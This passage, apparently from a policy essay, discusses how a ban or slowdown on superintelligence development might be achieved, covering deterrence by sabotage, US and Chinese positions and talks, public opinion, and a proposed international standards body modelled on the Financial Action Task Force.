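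The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weak points. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government would have to decide which training run justified a strike. It might start a war over a commercial product if it struck too early, or be too late if it waited. Sabotage also only delays a project, and the saboteur then has to find the next one, which will be harder as training becomes cheaper. Meanwhile, American companies have said they are trying to automate AI research, and China's leaders have responded publicly by calling for cooperation. Beijing may be sabotaging these projects in secret, or it may not yet consider them intolerable.

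Deterrence could support a treaty as well as replace one. Barrett's work suggests that a ban needs a punishment that does not hurt the punisher too much, and disabling one data centre might qualify. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on a similar threat, arguing that if the leaders of several major powers said clearly that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a head of government who disagreed with them would probably not risk it.

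### Where the politics stands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories came from both ends of American politics. Miotti mentions Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

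*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, is more modest. It asks for the tools a slowdown would need, but not for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to AI Frontiers.

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a voluntary slowdown, at least among American companies. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Elon Musk shared the call approvingly and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let independent auditors monitor his company. Amodei also wants an exemption from competition law, since a joint slowdown might otherwise count as illegal collusion. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law in November that would let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general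 pause. Miotti objects that slowing down does not remove the threat of extinction.

Sobel's British bill would also require the government to seek an international ban, but it has little chance of becoming law while ministers oppose it. The proposal by Sanders and Casar will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive because the Republicans did badly in November's midterm elections, but Trump could veto any bill it passed.

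Trump has rejected a slowdown. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China would win from efforts to slow AI, the Hindustan Times reports. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington that month, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average, and Lee cites a Stanford report that the performance gap has effectively disappeared. A president who believes in a long lead has more to give up by stopping, as Emery-Xu and colleagues would predict. His vice president, JD Vance, has sounded less certain. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

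American voters seem more cautious than their president. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its statement, 64% thought either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, found in 2025 that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, though people can support such rules and still oppose any ban.

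### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September. At the Washington summit the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date for the next round.

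The American side calls these talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", which can mislead because Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial", uses this name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the talks. The Chinese one uses the term "AI", and neither describes a ban. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

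The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to work together against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips overseas took effect the same day, over China's objections.

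Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, helps explain why the two governments have agreed on these points but not on a pause. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that some restraints, such as human control of lethal force and crisis communication, benefit a state whatever its rival does. An army whose systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first. A pause requires each side to give up an advantage and trust the other to do the same. So we can infer little from the agreements so far about whether either government would accept limits on development, though regular meetings might build some of the trust that limits would need.

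China's diplomacy has focused on spreading AI. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 38 member countries aim to help developing countries adopt AI, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. Xi's words about human control are compatible both with banning superintelligence and with building it in the hope that humans stay in charge.

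### A standards body instead of a treaty

Robert Trager, one of the scholars who looked for precedents in 2024, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes an international body that would set safety standards and judge whether each country's laws meet them. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had suggested a similar scheme.

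His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly, and puts those that do not on a grey or black list. It does not inspect banks itself. Banks elsewhere must take extra care with customers in a blacklisted country, and many stop doing business there. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards. A former designer of those standards also recommends the model for AI in Fortune (2026), arguing that it changed behaviour widely without decades of treaty ratification.

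An international AI body could require governments to ban models that pose serious biological risks, to make companies accept outside testing, and to let AI develop its own successors only under strict supervision. Members could refuse to trade AI technology with countries that did not meet these requirements. The Netherlands might withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory chips. Trager thinks that governments could set this up within months and that Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

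Other middle-sized powers also have leverage, since they could admit AI products to their markets only if the developers met common safety requirements. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes such a plan and says more than 30 political leaders have backed an international AI agency. Its supporters hope to have an agenda ready for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Trager's scheme avoids much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy because it checks countries' laws, which are public. For the same reason, it would be poor at catching a government that passed the required laws but broke them in a military laboratory. Trager would also collect data from computing suppliers and leading developers, which might expose a company that broke the rules but probably not an army with its own chips.

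It is also unclear who would blacklist the United States. Banks fear exclusion from the financial system largely because they need access to dollars, and the United States has used that dependence to support the standards. In AI, the United States and China are the two countries that standards would most need to restrain. The Netherlands and South Korea control equipment that American companies cannot do without, but they depend on American protection. A standards body could still turn a limit on development into ordinary law in many countries, so that those laws would be in place whenever the United States and China wanted a limit.
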